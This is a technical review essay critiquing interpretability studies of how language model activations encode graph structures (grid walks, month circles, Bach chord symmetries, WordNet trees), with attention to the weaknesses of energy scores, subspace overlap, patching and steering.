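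The layouts thus range from fairly strong to weak. At a correlation of 0.40, graph distance accounts for 16% of the variance in activation distances. When a model with such a weak layout fails a task, this may be because the layout is too imprecise to help.

### Applying a rule to the learned layout

Lepori and colleagues call their second task adaptive world modeling. The model first reads a walk and then several pairs of words that follow a spatial rule. Under the "two-step" rule, for example, each word maps to the one two places below it on the grid. The model then has to apply the same rule to a new word. Since the words' places are random, their ordinary meanings do not help.

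A model can partly solve the one-step rule by copying, because a word and the one below it often appear next to each other in the walk. Choosing a random neighbor would be right about 53% of the time on the line of 16, 52% on the line of 25, 33% on the 4×4 grid and 31% on the 5×5 grid. This shortcut doesn't work for the two-step rule, or for a third rule, used only on the 5×5 grid, that moves two places along one axis and one along the other.

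All four models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4×4 grid. Lepori and colleagues call this nontrivial, but a model could get close to the two-step result by elimination. Only eight pairs on the 4×4 grid fit the two-step rule. The prompt shows six of them, which use twelve different words, and the question adds a thirteenth. The answer must be one of the remaining three words, so guessing among them gives 33% accuracy without any knowledge of the grid.

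To check whether the rule was too hard, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit map that listed each word and its coordinates. Accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. The models can therefore infer such rules from examples, but this does not show that they had an equally precise map after reading the walk. The explicit map gave them exact coordinates that attention could look up, whereas they had to work out positions in the walk from noisy evidence.

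A model might also fail to connect the examples to the walk. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried a prompt with three rounds, each with a 500-word walk on the same 5×5 grid and three examples of the same rule. The models still performed poorly.

Four 2025 reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on lines. Their accuracy collapsed on grids, even though all but Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at predicting the next word of a grid walk. Both Gemini models scored near the maximum when they had the explicit map. Without it, they could often state that a walk came from a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, but the grading did not require them to put any word in the right place.

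Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with its written reasoning turned off. Lepori and colleagues speculate that this made the model rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty written analysis. The activations of these models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check this by calculating the Dirichlet energy.

### The layout fades in the examples

For the open models, Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the layout was still present when the model read the examples. They took the words that occurred both in the last part of the walk and in the examples, and calculated the all-pairs energy score from the words' activations in each place. The ratio of the two scores, called the relative energy, exceeded 1, which they interpret as a weaker layout in the examples.

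That interpretation requires the score for the examples to be in the numerator. The paper describes the inverse ratio, but then a value above 1 would mean that the examples had lower energy and a better fit. This is probably a slip, since the paper's comparison ratio, for words without context, has the walk in the denominator.

The ratio's possible range depends on how good the layout was in the walk. Given the scores in the table above, a complete loss of structure would raise the ratio to about 1.67 for Gemma 3 4B on its grid, but only 1.14 for OLMo-2-13B on its line. A ratio of 1.1 would therefore mean a slight loss for Gemma but most of the possible loss for OLMo.

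The score can also depend on how many times each word occurs. A 50-token window of the walk contains about three occurrences of each word on a sixteen-node grid, while each word appears only once in six two-step examples. The extra sampling noise from having fewer occurrences could by itself bring the score for the examples closer to chance. Drawing the same number of occurrences from the walk and the examples would remove this difference.

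If the fading is real, "inert" is not quite the right word, because the layout may be partly missing in the examples rather than present but unused. The models would then have failed to carry it over to a new part of the prompt. Neighbor averaging predicts this loss, because words in a walk follow their graph neighbors, while a two-step example pairs each word with one that is not its neighbor.

### A grid and a ring in one prompt

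Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed two competing graphs in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt is made of 100-token segments, and each segment is a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a ring of sixteen nodes. A mixture ratio sets the probability that a segment comes from the ring. In one version, both graphs use the same sixteen words, so a word's neighbors depend on which graph the segment comes from.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that, with an equal mixture and 1,400 tokens, both graphs appear at once in the class-mean activations at layer 26, in orthogonal subspaces. Two orthogonal planes take up four dimensions, but the paper's figures draw the grid's edges and then the ring's edges on the same PCA plots, which cannot show two separate planes. The orthogonality is therefore an impression from the plots until someone measures the angles between the activations' subspaces and the graphs' eigenvectors,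 which the paper lists as a next step.

They also argue that copying would produce one blended layout rather than two separable ones. But in the toy model from *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, neighbor averaging over an equal mixture can leave both layouts recoverable (previous section).

If the toy model starts from random vectors, the plane of the ring's lowest eigenvectors would contain about 27% of the total variance, and the corresponding plane for the grid about a quarter. Because these variances are similar, PCA might mix the two layouts. These figures are inferred from the toy model, not measured on Llama.

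Recovering a layout is also weak evidence. Sixteen random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are almost certainly linearly independent, so a linear readout can arrange them in any shape, including a grid, ring or star. The share of the variance that follows each graph is more informative.

A better test would compute the class means from ring segments alone. In those segments, a previous-token head can add only ring neighbors, so if the means still showed the grid, copying from the previous word could not explain it. The existing analysis pools all the segments, which hides any difference between the ring segments and the others.

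In *文脈内構造切替下での大規模言語モデルにおける文脈内表現学習の幾何学的解析*, Horiba and Yakoh (2026) switched graphs in longer blocks, giving Llama-3.2-1B 1,000 tokens from one graph, 1,000 from another and 1,000 from the first again. When the two graphs used the same words but had no edges in common, the energy fell to similarly low values for both. But the model's predictions followed the current graph, and its accuracy on the other graph dropped sharply. Horiba and Yakoh conclude that there is a gap between smooth representations and the model's output.

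However, their normalization divides by the number of edges and the number of coordinates, not by the activations' spread. If the class means moved closer together, or averaging removed noise from them, the energy would fall for both graphs even if neither layout improved.

When the second graph used new words, the energy of the first graph stayed low. This has been interpreted as the model keeping the old structure, but the old words did not occur in the second block, and later text cannot change activations the model has already computed. Any model of this kind would therefore show the same persistence.

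### An energy score that rises as the ring appears

In Kowalyshyn and colleagues' prompts with only a ring, the ring is partly visible in the PCA plot at 200 tokens and clear at 1,400. Yet their degree-weighted score rose from 0.785 to 0.828, which means that the fit fell from 28% of the way between chance and a perfect ring to 24%.

One possible explanation is that the two scores cover different words. The calculation includes only words that occur in a trailing window of the prompt, and a short walk on the ring misses many of the ring's words. The walk takes 28 steps on average to reach eight different nodes and 120 to reach all sixteen. Ransome avoids part of this problem by averaging the latest four occurrences of each word, however long ago they were, but he still has to leave out words that have not appeared yet.

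If the early score covered eight consecutive nodes, those nodes form a path with a chance level of 1.15 and a minimum of 0.10. A score of 0.785 would then be 35% of the way from chance to the minimum. Correcting for the missing nodes would make the later decline larger, so it cannot reconcile the score with the plots.

The score and the plots can still both be right. As in the earlier example, a circle with only 24% of the spread can appear in the first two PCA components at a score of 0.83. A slightly better score can also go with a less clear plot. Suppose that early in the prompt, 13% of the spread follows the two slowest waves around the ring, 26% follows each of the next two pairs, and the rest is divided evenly among the sharper waves. The score is 0.79, but the first two components do not show a simple ring. If the representations then change to the state that scores 0.83, the circle's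 share grows from 13% to 24%, but the score worsens because the loss of moderately smooth patterns outweighs that growth. Subspace overlap would detect the circle's growth.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also argue from behavior. They fit a model in which a more complex graph needs more evidence, and find that Llama learns the ring faster than the grid. They consider this incompatible with induction heads, which should treat all graphs alike. Their measure of complexity is four bits per edge, which gives 64 bits for the ring's 16 edges and 96 for the grid's 24. At any prompt length, each edge of the ring has therefore appeared 1.5 times as often as each edge of the grid. A copying circuit that becomes more reliable with repetition would also learn the ring faster.

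### Replacing and steering activations

For their causal tests, Kowalyshyn and colleagues pair a "clean" prompt from one graph with a "corrupt" prompt from the other, both ending in the same word. They measure which graph the model's predictions fit better using logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible next words. They take the average logit of the word's neighbors in the clean graph and subtract the average for its neighbors in the corrupt graph.

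Activation patching means running the corrupt prompt but replacing the activation of its last word at one layer with the activation from the clean prompt. An effect of 0 means the model's preference did not change, and 1 means it fully matches the clean run. The last column below covers only neighbors whose edges never appeared in the corrupt prompt, and a positive value means the model favors them. The results are for 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts.

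| Layer (of 32) | Patching effect | Contrast for edges absent from the corrupt prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The patched activation thus contains enough information to change which graph the predictions follow. But patching late in the network leaves few layers that could alter the result, and patching after the last layer would give an effect of 1 by construction. The value at layer 30 would therefore be about the same however the model made its predictions.

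Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat edges absent from the corrupt prompt as a test of whether the model only replays transitions. But the replacement activation comes from the clean prompt, which contains those edges. A grid walk of 1,400 tokens crosses each edge about 58 times on average, so an induction circuit could have copied the neighbor's identity into the activation before the researchers transferred it to the corrupt prompt. Ruling out copying would require edges that are absent from both prompts.

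Their steering experiment changes less of the activation. They average the last word's activation over 1,000 grid prompts and over 1,000 ring prompts, then add the difference between the two averages to the activations in new ring prompts. Multiplied by five, this difference vector recovers 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs. A random vector of the same length recovers 0.019, and a vector calculated after shuffling the graph labels recovers −0.006. Reversing the difference vector moves predictions the other way, with an effect of −0.192.

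The controls show that the vector's direction matters, but at its natural size the vector recovers only 0.087 of the contrast. The average difference between grid and ring prompts therefore accounts for little of the model's preference. Kowalyshyn and colleagues similarly conclude that patching transfers finer information about edges or context that one shared vector cannot carry.

Word frequency could explain part of the steering effect if the words kept their places across prompts. A grid walk visits corner words half as often as inner words, while a ring walk visits all words equally. Averaged over all possible last words, corner words make up 17% of the grid side of the contrast and 25% of the ring side. A vector that only lowered the logits of corner words would therefore raise the contrast without containing any information about edges. Shuffling the graph labels also removes this frequency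 difference, so this confound would not show up in that control. Comparing two rings with the same words in different orders would avoid the problem.

### Use in one task and not in another

The patching and steering tests ask for the next word right after the walk, as does the prefilled condition of Lepori and colleagues, in which their models also succeeded. Their negative results come from tasks that ask for the word after a delay or require the model to apply a new rule. Both sets of results can hold if a model can use information to choose its next step in a walk but cannot apply it elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues would call such a representation deployable in the context that produced it, but not flexibly deployable.

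Neither design isolates the effect of the layout. Patching moves the whole activation, including anything an induction circuit has already copied into it, so it shows that the activation affects the prediction but not that the words' positions in the layout do. The rule task shows that the models do not reliably use what they learned from a walk to answer correctly. The layout may still help them continue the walk, as Ransome's removal experiment suggests it might. The studies also used different models, instruction-tuned Gemma and OLMo in one and base Llama in the other.

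More selective interventions give mixed results. *Priors in Time* (2025) isolates the part of an activation that earlier tokens predict and edits it to move the last word to another node of a nine-node graph. For four of the nine nodes, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied. Editing the other kinds of representation it compared did not have this effect.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that worked examples can get models to use such representations, which would limit how far the negative results generalize. Its intervention subtracts the graph-related part of each word's average activation wherever the word occurs in the final walk. The control makes an equally large change in random directions. This is stricter than removing a random subspace, which barely changes the activations. But words differ very little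 along random directions, so the control has to greatly enlarge a small component before subtracting it to match the size of the intervention. It therefore disturbs the activations without removing much information about which word is which.

The rule task could help distinguish use of the graph from copying. An experimenter could change only the question word's layout coordinates, moving it elsewhere on the grid, and then check whether the answer changes to the word two places below the new position. The walk never puts a word next to the one two places below it, so copying a successor could not produce that answer.

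## Months in a circle: one layout fits many graphs

In the random-walk experiments, researchers knew which graph to test because they had designed it. Language models arrange months in a circle after ordinary training, without a designed graph, so anyone scoring the circle must first choose which months to connect. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often months appear near each other in text. Its derivation also helps explain why many different graphs fit the circle.

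### From word counts to waves

The derivation starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn it only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability of finding words i and j within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting more. The normalized co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

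This is 0 if the two words occur independently, 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and at most 2. Earlier work showed that training such a model roughly amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of M. A word's coordinate along each component is its entry in the corresponding eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. Write C(d) for the value at an interval of d months. Each row of the months' part of M is then the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying this matrix by a wave that completes k cycles per year gives

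Σ_j C(j − i) cos(2πkj/12) = ĉ_k cos(2πki/12), where ĉ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same d months ahead and d months back. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector whatever the values of C, and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Using the two waves as coordinates places the months on a circle in steps of 30k degrees, with a radius proportional to √ĉ_k.

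C decides only which circle is largest. In Wikipedia, it falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. If each extra month multiplies it by r, and one adds the contributions from earlier and later years, then up to an overall scale

ĉ_k = (1 − r²) / ((1 − r)² + rλ_k)

Here λ_k = 2 − 2cos(2πk/12) is the Laplacian eigenvalue of a ring of twelve. This expression decreases as λ_k grows, so the slowest waves come first, as with neighbor averaging, and PCA shows the months in calendar order. But training extracted the leading eigenvectors of a table of word statistics and never used a ring.

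### How well the months fit

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on embeddings of 25,000 words, trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, and on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave Gemma the sentence "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and took the activation at the last token. Plots of both show the months in a circle, and the matrices of dot products also resemble the predicted ones. The exception is May, whose embedding also reflects the verb "may", so they left it out when computing the embeddings' principal components. In Gemma, May stays off the circle at every layer when the input is only the month's name, but moves toward the circle from layer to layer when the input is the full sentence, because Gemma can use the context to separate the two meanings.

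Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Replacing each pair's co-occurrence with the average for its interval accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs. The first four components of the resulting embeddings were close to pure waves:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Main wave | Share of the component in that wave |
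|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | k = 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.59 | k = 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | k = 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | k = 2 | 0.88 |

The first two shares average 0.925, which is the subspace overlap with the ring's lowest eigenvectors. The chance level is 2/11, or 0.18. After rotation to the best match, the predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which fell to 0.35 when the months were shuffled. Perfect symmetry would make the first two eigenvalues equal, but the measured ones describe an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

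Part of this match could come from how Storan and colleagues filtered the word "may". They kept only the 3,129 of its 19,115 occurrences that were next to another month or in certain positions next to a number, which raised the cosine from 0.90 to 0.96. But selecting occurrences next to other months could itself strengthen May's links to April and June.

### Three graphs for the same circle

Any graph that treats all months alike, joining each one to the months at the same chosen intervals, has these same waves as eigenvectors. Only the eigenvalues differ:

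| Months joined | Eigenvalues for k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apart | 0.27, 1, 2, 3, 3.73, 4 | k = 1 |
| 1 and 2 apart | 1.27, 4, 6, 6, 4.73, 4 | k = 1 |
| 5 apart | 3.73, 1, 2, 3, 0.27, 4 | k = 5 |

The first two graphs have the same lowest pair of nonconstant eigenvectors, so a two-dimensional subspace overlap is the same for both, whatever the activations. The overlap cannot show whether a model relates January to March directly or only through February.

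The third graph is also a single ring, running January, June, November, April, September and so on through all twelve months. Its eigenvectors are the same six sets of waves, but the k = 1 and k = 5 waves swap eigenvalues. A perfect calendar circle is therefore slow on the first graph but jagged on the third, and its overlap with the lowest pair of eigenvectors is 1 for the first graph and 0 for the third.

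Energy can separate the first two graphs, though not for a perfect circle, which has the lowest possible energy on both. The measured embeddings also contain k = 2 waves. Treating the four components above as pure waves and ignoring the rest, 70% of the variance follows k = 1 and 30% follows k = 2. The degree-weighted scores are then:

| Months joined | Score | Lowest possible score | Progress from chance (1.09) to the minimum |
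|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apart | 0.25 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1 and 2 apart | 0.52 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 5 apart | 1.45 | 0.13 | none; worse than chance |

The plain ring has the lowest score, but this is weak evidence that it is the right graph. When a graph joins months at two intervals with equal weight, its score is the average of the scores for each interval alone, here 0.25 and 0.80. Adding a longer interval therefore raises the score whenever distance grows with the interval, as it does on any calendar circle. Choosing the graph with the lowest energy would favor the shortest edges even if the text also links months two apart, as an exponential C implies.

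### Weights, thresholds and neighbor counts

A researcher who builds the graph from data has to set a cutoff for which pairs to join. Since co-occurrence falls with the interval, lowering the cutoff adds longer intervals one at a time:

| Months joined | Lowest waves | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apart | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| Up to 2 apart | k = 1 | k = 2 and k = 6, tied |
| Up to 3 apart | k = 1 | k = 4 |
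| Up to 4 apart | k = 1 | k = 3 and k = 6, tied |
| Up to 5 apart | k = 1, 3 and 5, tied | k = 2, 4 and 6, tied |
| All pairs | all tied | none |

The calendar circle remains the lowest pair over most of this range, so the two-dimensional overlap is fairly robust, but a four-dimensional overlap is not. For the embeddings measured by Storan and colleagues, the four-dimensional overlap falls from at least 0.91 on the plain ring to at most 0.55 when edges join months up to three apart. The chance level is 0.36.

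Setting the number of neighbors instead of a distance cutoff involves similar choices. Joining each month to its two nearest neighbors on the circle gives the plain ring, and joining it to four adds edges between months two apart. *Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection* (2019) warns that both kinds of graph are highly sensitive to these settings. *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction* (2011) finds that a standard spectral clustering method gives systematically different results when edges join nearest neighbors than when they join all points within a fixed distance.

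Edge weights can also change the order of the eigenvectors. Suppose edges between adjacent months have weight 1 and edges between months two apart have weight w. The k = 1 waves have eigenvalue 0.27 + w, while the alternating k = 6 wave stays at 4 because it has the same value at months two apart. When w exceeds 1, the alternating wave has a lower eigenvalue than the k = 2 waves. When w exceeds 3.73, it has the lowest eigenvalue of any nonconstant wave, and the graph mainly separates odd months from even ones.

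Every month has the same total edge weight in each of these graphs, so the ordinary and degree-normalized Laplacians have the same eigenvectors. The eigenvectors would differ for a graph weighted by raw co-occurrence counts. In the sample used by Storan and colleagues, "may" occurs about six times as often as any other month, so May would probably have a much larger total weight than the rest. Correcting for frequency, as M does, creates the opposite problem, because the many uses of "may" as a verb make May's links to other months look weak.

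### Removing the edges and keeping the circle

If direct co-occurrence between months produced the circle, removing that co-occurrence should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they left the text unchanged and instead set P_ij = P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes the corresponding entries of M zero. This isolates direct co-occurrence better than deleting the sentences would, because deletion would also remove co-occurrences between months and other words.

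Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, again with May left out of the PCA. Their dot products closely matched the co-occurrences that Karkada and colleagues had removed. The embeddings recovered this information and the order of the months from the seasonal words around them. "Ski," for example, occurs more often near December than near August, while "beach" occurs more often near August.

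To check this, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still leaving out any co-occurrence between months. The months again formed a circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, they did not recover the order. With words drawn from the 100 most seasonal, the reconstruction error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less.

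A small calculation shows how the circle survives. Suppose each month has h seasonal words that peak at the same time of year, and all these words have the same pattern of co-occurrence as the months. For each wave, the months and their seasonal words contribute to a shared eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is (1 + h)ĉ_k before the deletion. Afterwards it is

½(h + √(h² + 4h)) ĉ_k

The months' circle in this eigenvector shrinks to 67% of its original radius with one seasonal word per month, but only to 92% with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove the general version, in which eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words while the deletion always changes 144 entries.

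A graph that links only months that directly co-occur would have no edges after this deletion. Its energy would be zero for every arrangement, and it would have no low eigenvectors to compare with the circle. A larger graph that included the seasonal words would still connect December to January through words such as "ski". Whether a co-occurrence graph can account for the circle therefore depends on which words the researcher includes as nodes. The calendar ring still describes the geometry well, but its edges need not match the associations from which the model learned that geometry.

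The deletion test uses word embeddings, and the proof relies on a simplified model in which season is the main influence on co-occurrence. An appendix adds other attributes, such as gender, which occupy separate components. Neither the test nor the proof shows that a language model trained on the altered statistics would keep the circle.

### When the activations choose the graph

If we avoid choosing a graph by hand and instead join the concepts whose activations are closest, the graph will score well by construction, because energy measures whether joined concepts have similar activations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses the terms circular analysis and double dipping for the general error of using the same data to decide what to test and then to test it.

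A label shuffle does not correct the problem. Twelve nodes can form about 20 million different rings. If a researcher picks the ring with the lowest energy for a given set of activations, shuffling the labels is equivalent to trying the other rings, none of which can have lower energy. The p-value would be near its minimum even if the activations were pure noise.

Some methods deliberately choose the graph this way. *How to learn a graph from smooth signals* (2016) and *Learning graphs from data* (2018) look for a graph on which the given data vary little along the edges. In an example from the second paper, the same data have an energy of 1 on one graph and 5 on another. Minimizing energy alone is not enough, because removing every edge reduces it to zero. *Large Scale Graph Learning from Smooth Signals* (2017) therefore adds a term that prevents this and controls how many edges the graph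 has. The learned graph is a summary of the data, so its low energy is not evidence for a hypothesis about them.

A fair test needs a graph from a source other than the representations being tested, such as the calendar or a separate text collection. A researcher could also build the graph from some occurrences of each month and score it on others. This guards against fitting noise, but any reproducible layout would pass, even one unrelated to the calendar.

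### Chords, stars and rival symmetries

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from months to other symmetries. A mathematical group is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, such as moving every month forward by some number of places. If these changes leave the co-occurrence statistics the same, the embeddings consist of basic patterns determined by the group, called irreducible representations. For shifts of the calendar, these patterns are the waves.

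Storan and colleagues' main new case is music. The 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) have two kinds of symmetry. Transposition moves every note by the same number of semitones, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. They counted how often these chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. The predicted pattern matched the first two components of the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord, compared with 0.40 after shuffling the chords.

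This pattern is a real example of the ring with steps of five. Raising a major chord by one semitone moves it 150 degrees around the circle, so neighboring major chords on the circle are five or seven semitones apart. Musicians call this order the circle of fifths. Testing the major chords against a ring of semitones would therefore miss the circle, just as testing the months against the ring with steps of five misses the calendar circle.

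Storan and colleagues also compare rival symmetries, which a single label shuffle cannot do. For each symmetry, they average the entries of M that should be equal under it and measure how much of the variation remains. Transposition with inversion keeps 82% of the variation using 19 free values. Transposition alone keeps 83% but needs 26. The PLR group, another symmetry from music theory, also has 19 free values but keeps only 44%, so the number of free values does not by itself explain the 82%.

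They then fit each version to some chorales and predict the embeddings of others. The unaveraged matrix predicts slightly better than any symmetry when fitted to half of the chorales. With only twelve chorales, transposition with inversion predicts best, and the unaveraged matrix needs about fifty to match it. Researchers could compare concept graphs the same way, choosing the edges on one set of texts and measuring the fit on another.

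But symmetry alone cannot identify the graph. Every graph in the tables above treats all months alike, including the one that joins months one apart and the one that joins months five apart. Finding waves in the embeddings therefore supports all of these graphs. Choosing among them requires the sizes of the waves, which come from C and vary between text collections.

In a third example, from astronomy, language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues show that the activations also contain the finer patterns their theory predicts. In Mistral Large 2, the cosine between actual and predicted positions on the sphere is 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. To find the sphere in ordinary text, they searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to co-occur,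 so they selected this part of the evidence by the result they were looking for. Embeddings from these four books gave a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling.

That shuffle did not repeat the selection of books, so some could have passed by luck. But all four passed with p-values of about 0.01 or less, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them. The result shows that some stargazing guides contain the sphere, though the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample had almost no such correlation.

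### The same circle from a task

A circle can come from co-occurrence in the data or from the computation a network has to perform. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) train networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months form a circle because nearby months tend to occur in the same passages. Networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, also form circles, although their data contain no correlations between numbers. These networks need the sine and cosine of each number's angle to compute the answer.

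Prieto and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the number vectors. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions and 3% when they removed only those directions. They suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether the layout matches correlations in the data. This works when the data have no such correlations, but it cannot settle the case of months in a language model, because the correlations are present in text and questions about dates could also favor a circular layout.

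Their compression experiments also show that cyclic statistics do not always produce a circle. A network with a nonlinear output learned twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it placed them at right angles to each other. If all twelve vectors are at right angles and equally long, every pair is equally far apart, and every graph scores exactly at chance.

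Date questions directly test whether a language model calculates with its circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model has the circle at the word "August", but it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the activation from such a question into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month.

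A calendar ring would be the wrong graph at the layer and token where this addition happens, because the activations distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both mean September. The answers form a circle at that token only several layers later. A researcher therefore has to choose the layer and token as well as the graph, and a good score at the month's name is weak evidence of how the model works out the answer.

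A circular layout also leaves open whether the positions between nodes mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, where a position between two days could represent, for example, a time of day. Mentioning a clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Energy and subspace overlap use one average vector per day, so they can't distinguish seven separate states from points on a continuous ring.

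## WordNet trees: eigenvector overlap against shuffled labels

Several graphs fit the calendar circle, so its scores depend on which months the researcher connects. For categories such as plants and animals, WordNet already provides a graph. It is a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning and links each noun to a more general one, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". Nava and Wyart compared this graph with word vectors in the most carefully controlled use of subspace overlap so far.

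### From a dictionary to a predicted similarity matrix

Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns that have one clear main sense and form a single token in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. When a noun had more than one broader term above it in WordNet, they kept the one that places it deepest in the hierarchy. They then joined each selected noun to its nearest selected ancestor to form a tree, in which the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them.

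They measured co-occurrence in English Wikipedia with the same normalized statistic as in the study of months. After sampling 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6, they fitted an exponential curve to the averages:

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

Each extra step reduces the value to 29% of what it was. The curve gives 0.57 for a word and its parent, 0.17 at two steps and 0.05 at three. This means a word and its parent occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, words two steps apart 1.2 times as often, and words three steps apart hardly more often than by chance. The decline also appears among pairs whose lowest common ancestor is equally deep in the tree, so it is not due only to close pairs tending to share a more specific ancestor.

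A function like f, which turns a distance into a similarity, is called a kernel. Applying it to the distance between every pair of words in a tree gives a predicted similarity matrix, or Gram matrix, whose eigenvectors are the reference for the overlap score. The factor 1.967 doesn't affect the eigenvectors, so they depend on only one fitted number. Nava and Wyart fitted that number on the whole vocabulary instead of on each tree they tested.

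### Why the largest eigenvectors split the tree

The theorem concerns perfect binary trees, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children and all the bottom words are equally deep. Swapping the two halves below any word leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen from two kinds of pattern. A depth pattern has the same value for all words on a level. A split pattern has opposite signs in the two halves below one particular word and is zero everywhere else.

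Split patterns stay separate from the rest because multiplying one by the similarity matrix still gives zero outside the split subtree. A word outside the subtree is equally far from matching words in the two halves, so their contributions have equal size and opposite sign, and they cancel.

The order holds because the matrix block for the splits of a small subtree is a principal submatrix of the block for the splits of a taller one. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, a principal submatrix of a symmetric matrix cannot have a larger top eigenvalue than the full matrix. The leading split at the root therefore has an eigenvalue at least as large as those of the leading splits one level down, and the same holds at each level below. This is true for any kernel that depends only on distance. If the kernel is also positive, the largest eigenvalue overall belongs to an eigenvector that depends only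 on depth and has only positive values.

For a tree of seven organism words, the fitted kernel gives these leading eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Organism | Plant | Animal | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

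The top eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and carries little information about the branches. The next one separates plants from animals. In their organism example, Nava and Wyart find the same sequence in the matrices measured from both word embeddings and Gemma.

The flower–tree and bird–fish splits have the same eigenvalue, so a measured eigenvector may mix them. This is why Nava and Wyart compare subspaces. The next eigenvalue in this small tree is 1.73, only 4% lower, so a little noise could also mix its depth pattern with the two splits.

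### The test on fifteen-word trees

The main test uses trees of depth 3, with one word at the root and two, four and eight words at the levels below. Twenty-one root words have enough descendants for this test. For each root, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees, with every valid tree equally likely, or used all of them when there were fewer.

Nava and Wyart compared two kinds of vector with the prediction. The word2vec-style embeddings come directly from the leading 2,048 eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table. Gemma's unembeddings are the weights the model uses to score each possible next token, so they do not vary with context and require no averaging over occurrences. Nava and Wyart centered the unembeddings and whitened them, rescaling them so that the full vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

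For each tree, they calculated the overlap between the top k eigenvectors of the measured and predicted matrices, for every k from 1 to 15. They then subtracted k/15, the overlap expected for a random subspace, from each overlap and summed the 15 differences. This sum, the alignment area, averages 0 for random subspaces and can be at most 7.

For trees under "organism" and "cognition", the overlap of both kinds of vector is well above the shuffled curves, and the alignment area is above its baseline for all 21 roots. The paper plots the overlap at each k but doesn't list the values, so the size of the effect is harder to state than its direction. The shaded bands show one standard deviation across trees and are not confidence intervals. Many trees under the same root share words, so 5,000 trees provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 separate sets of words would.

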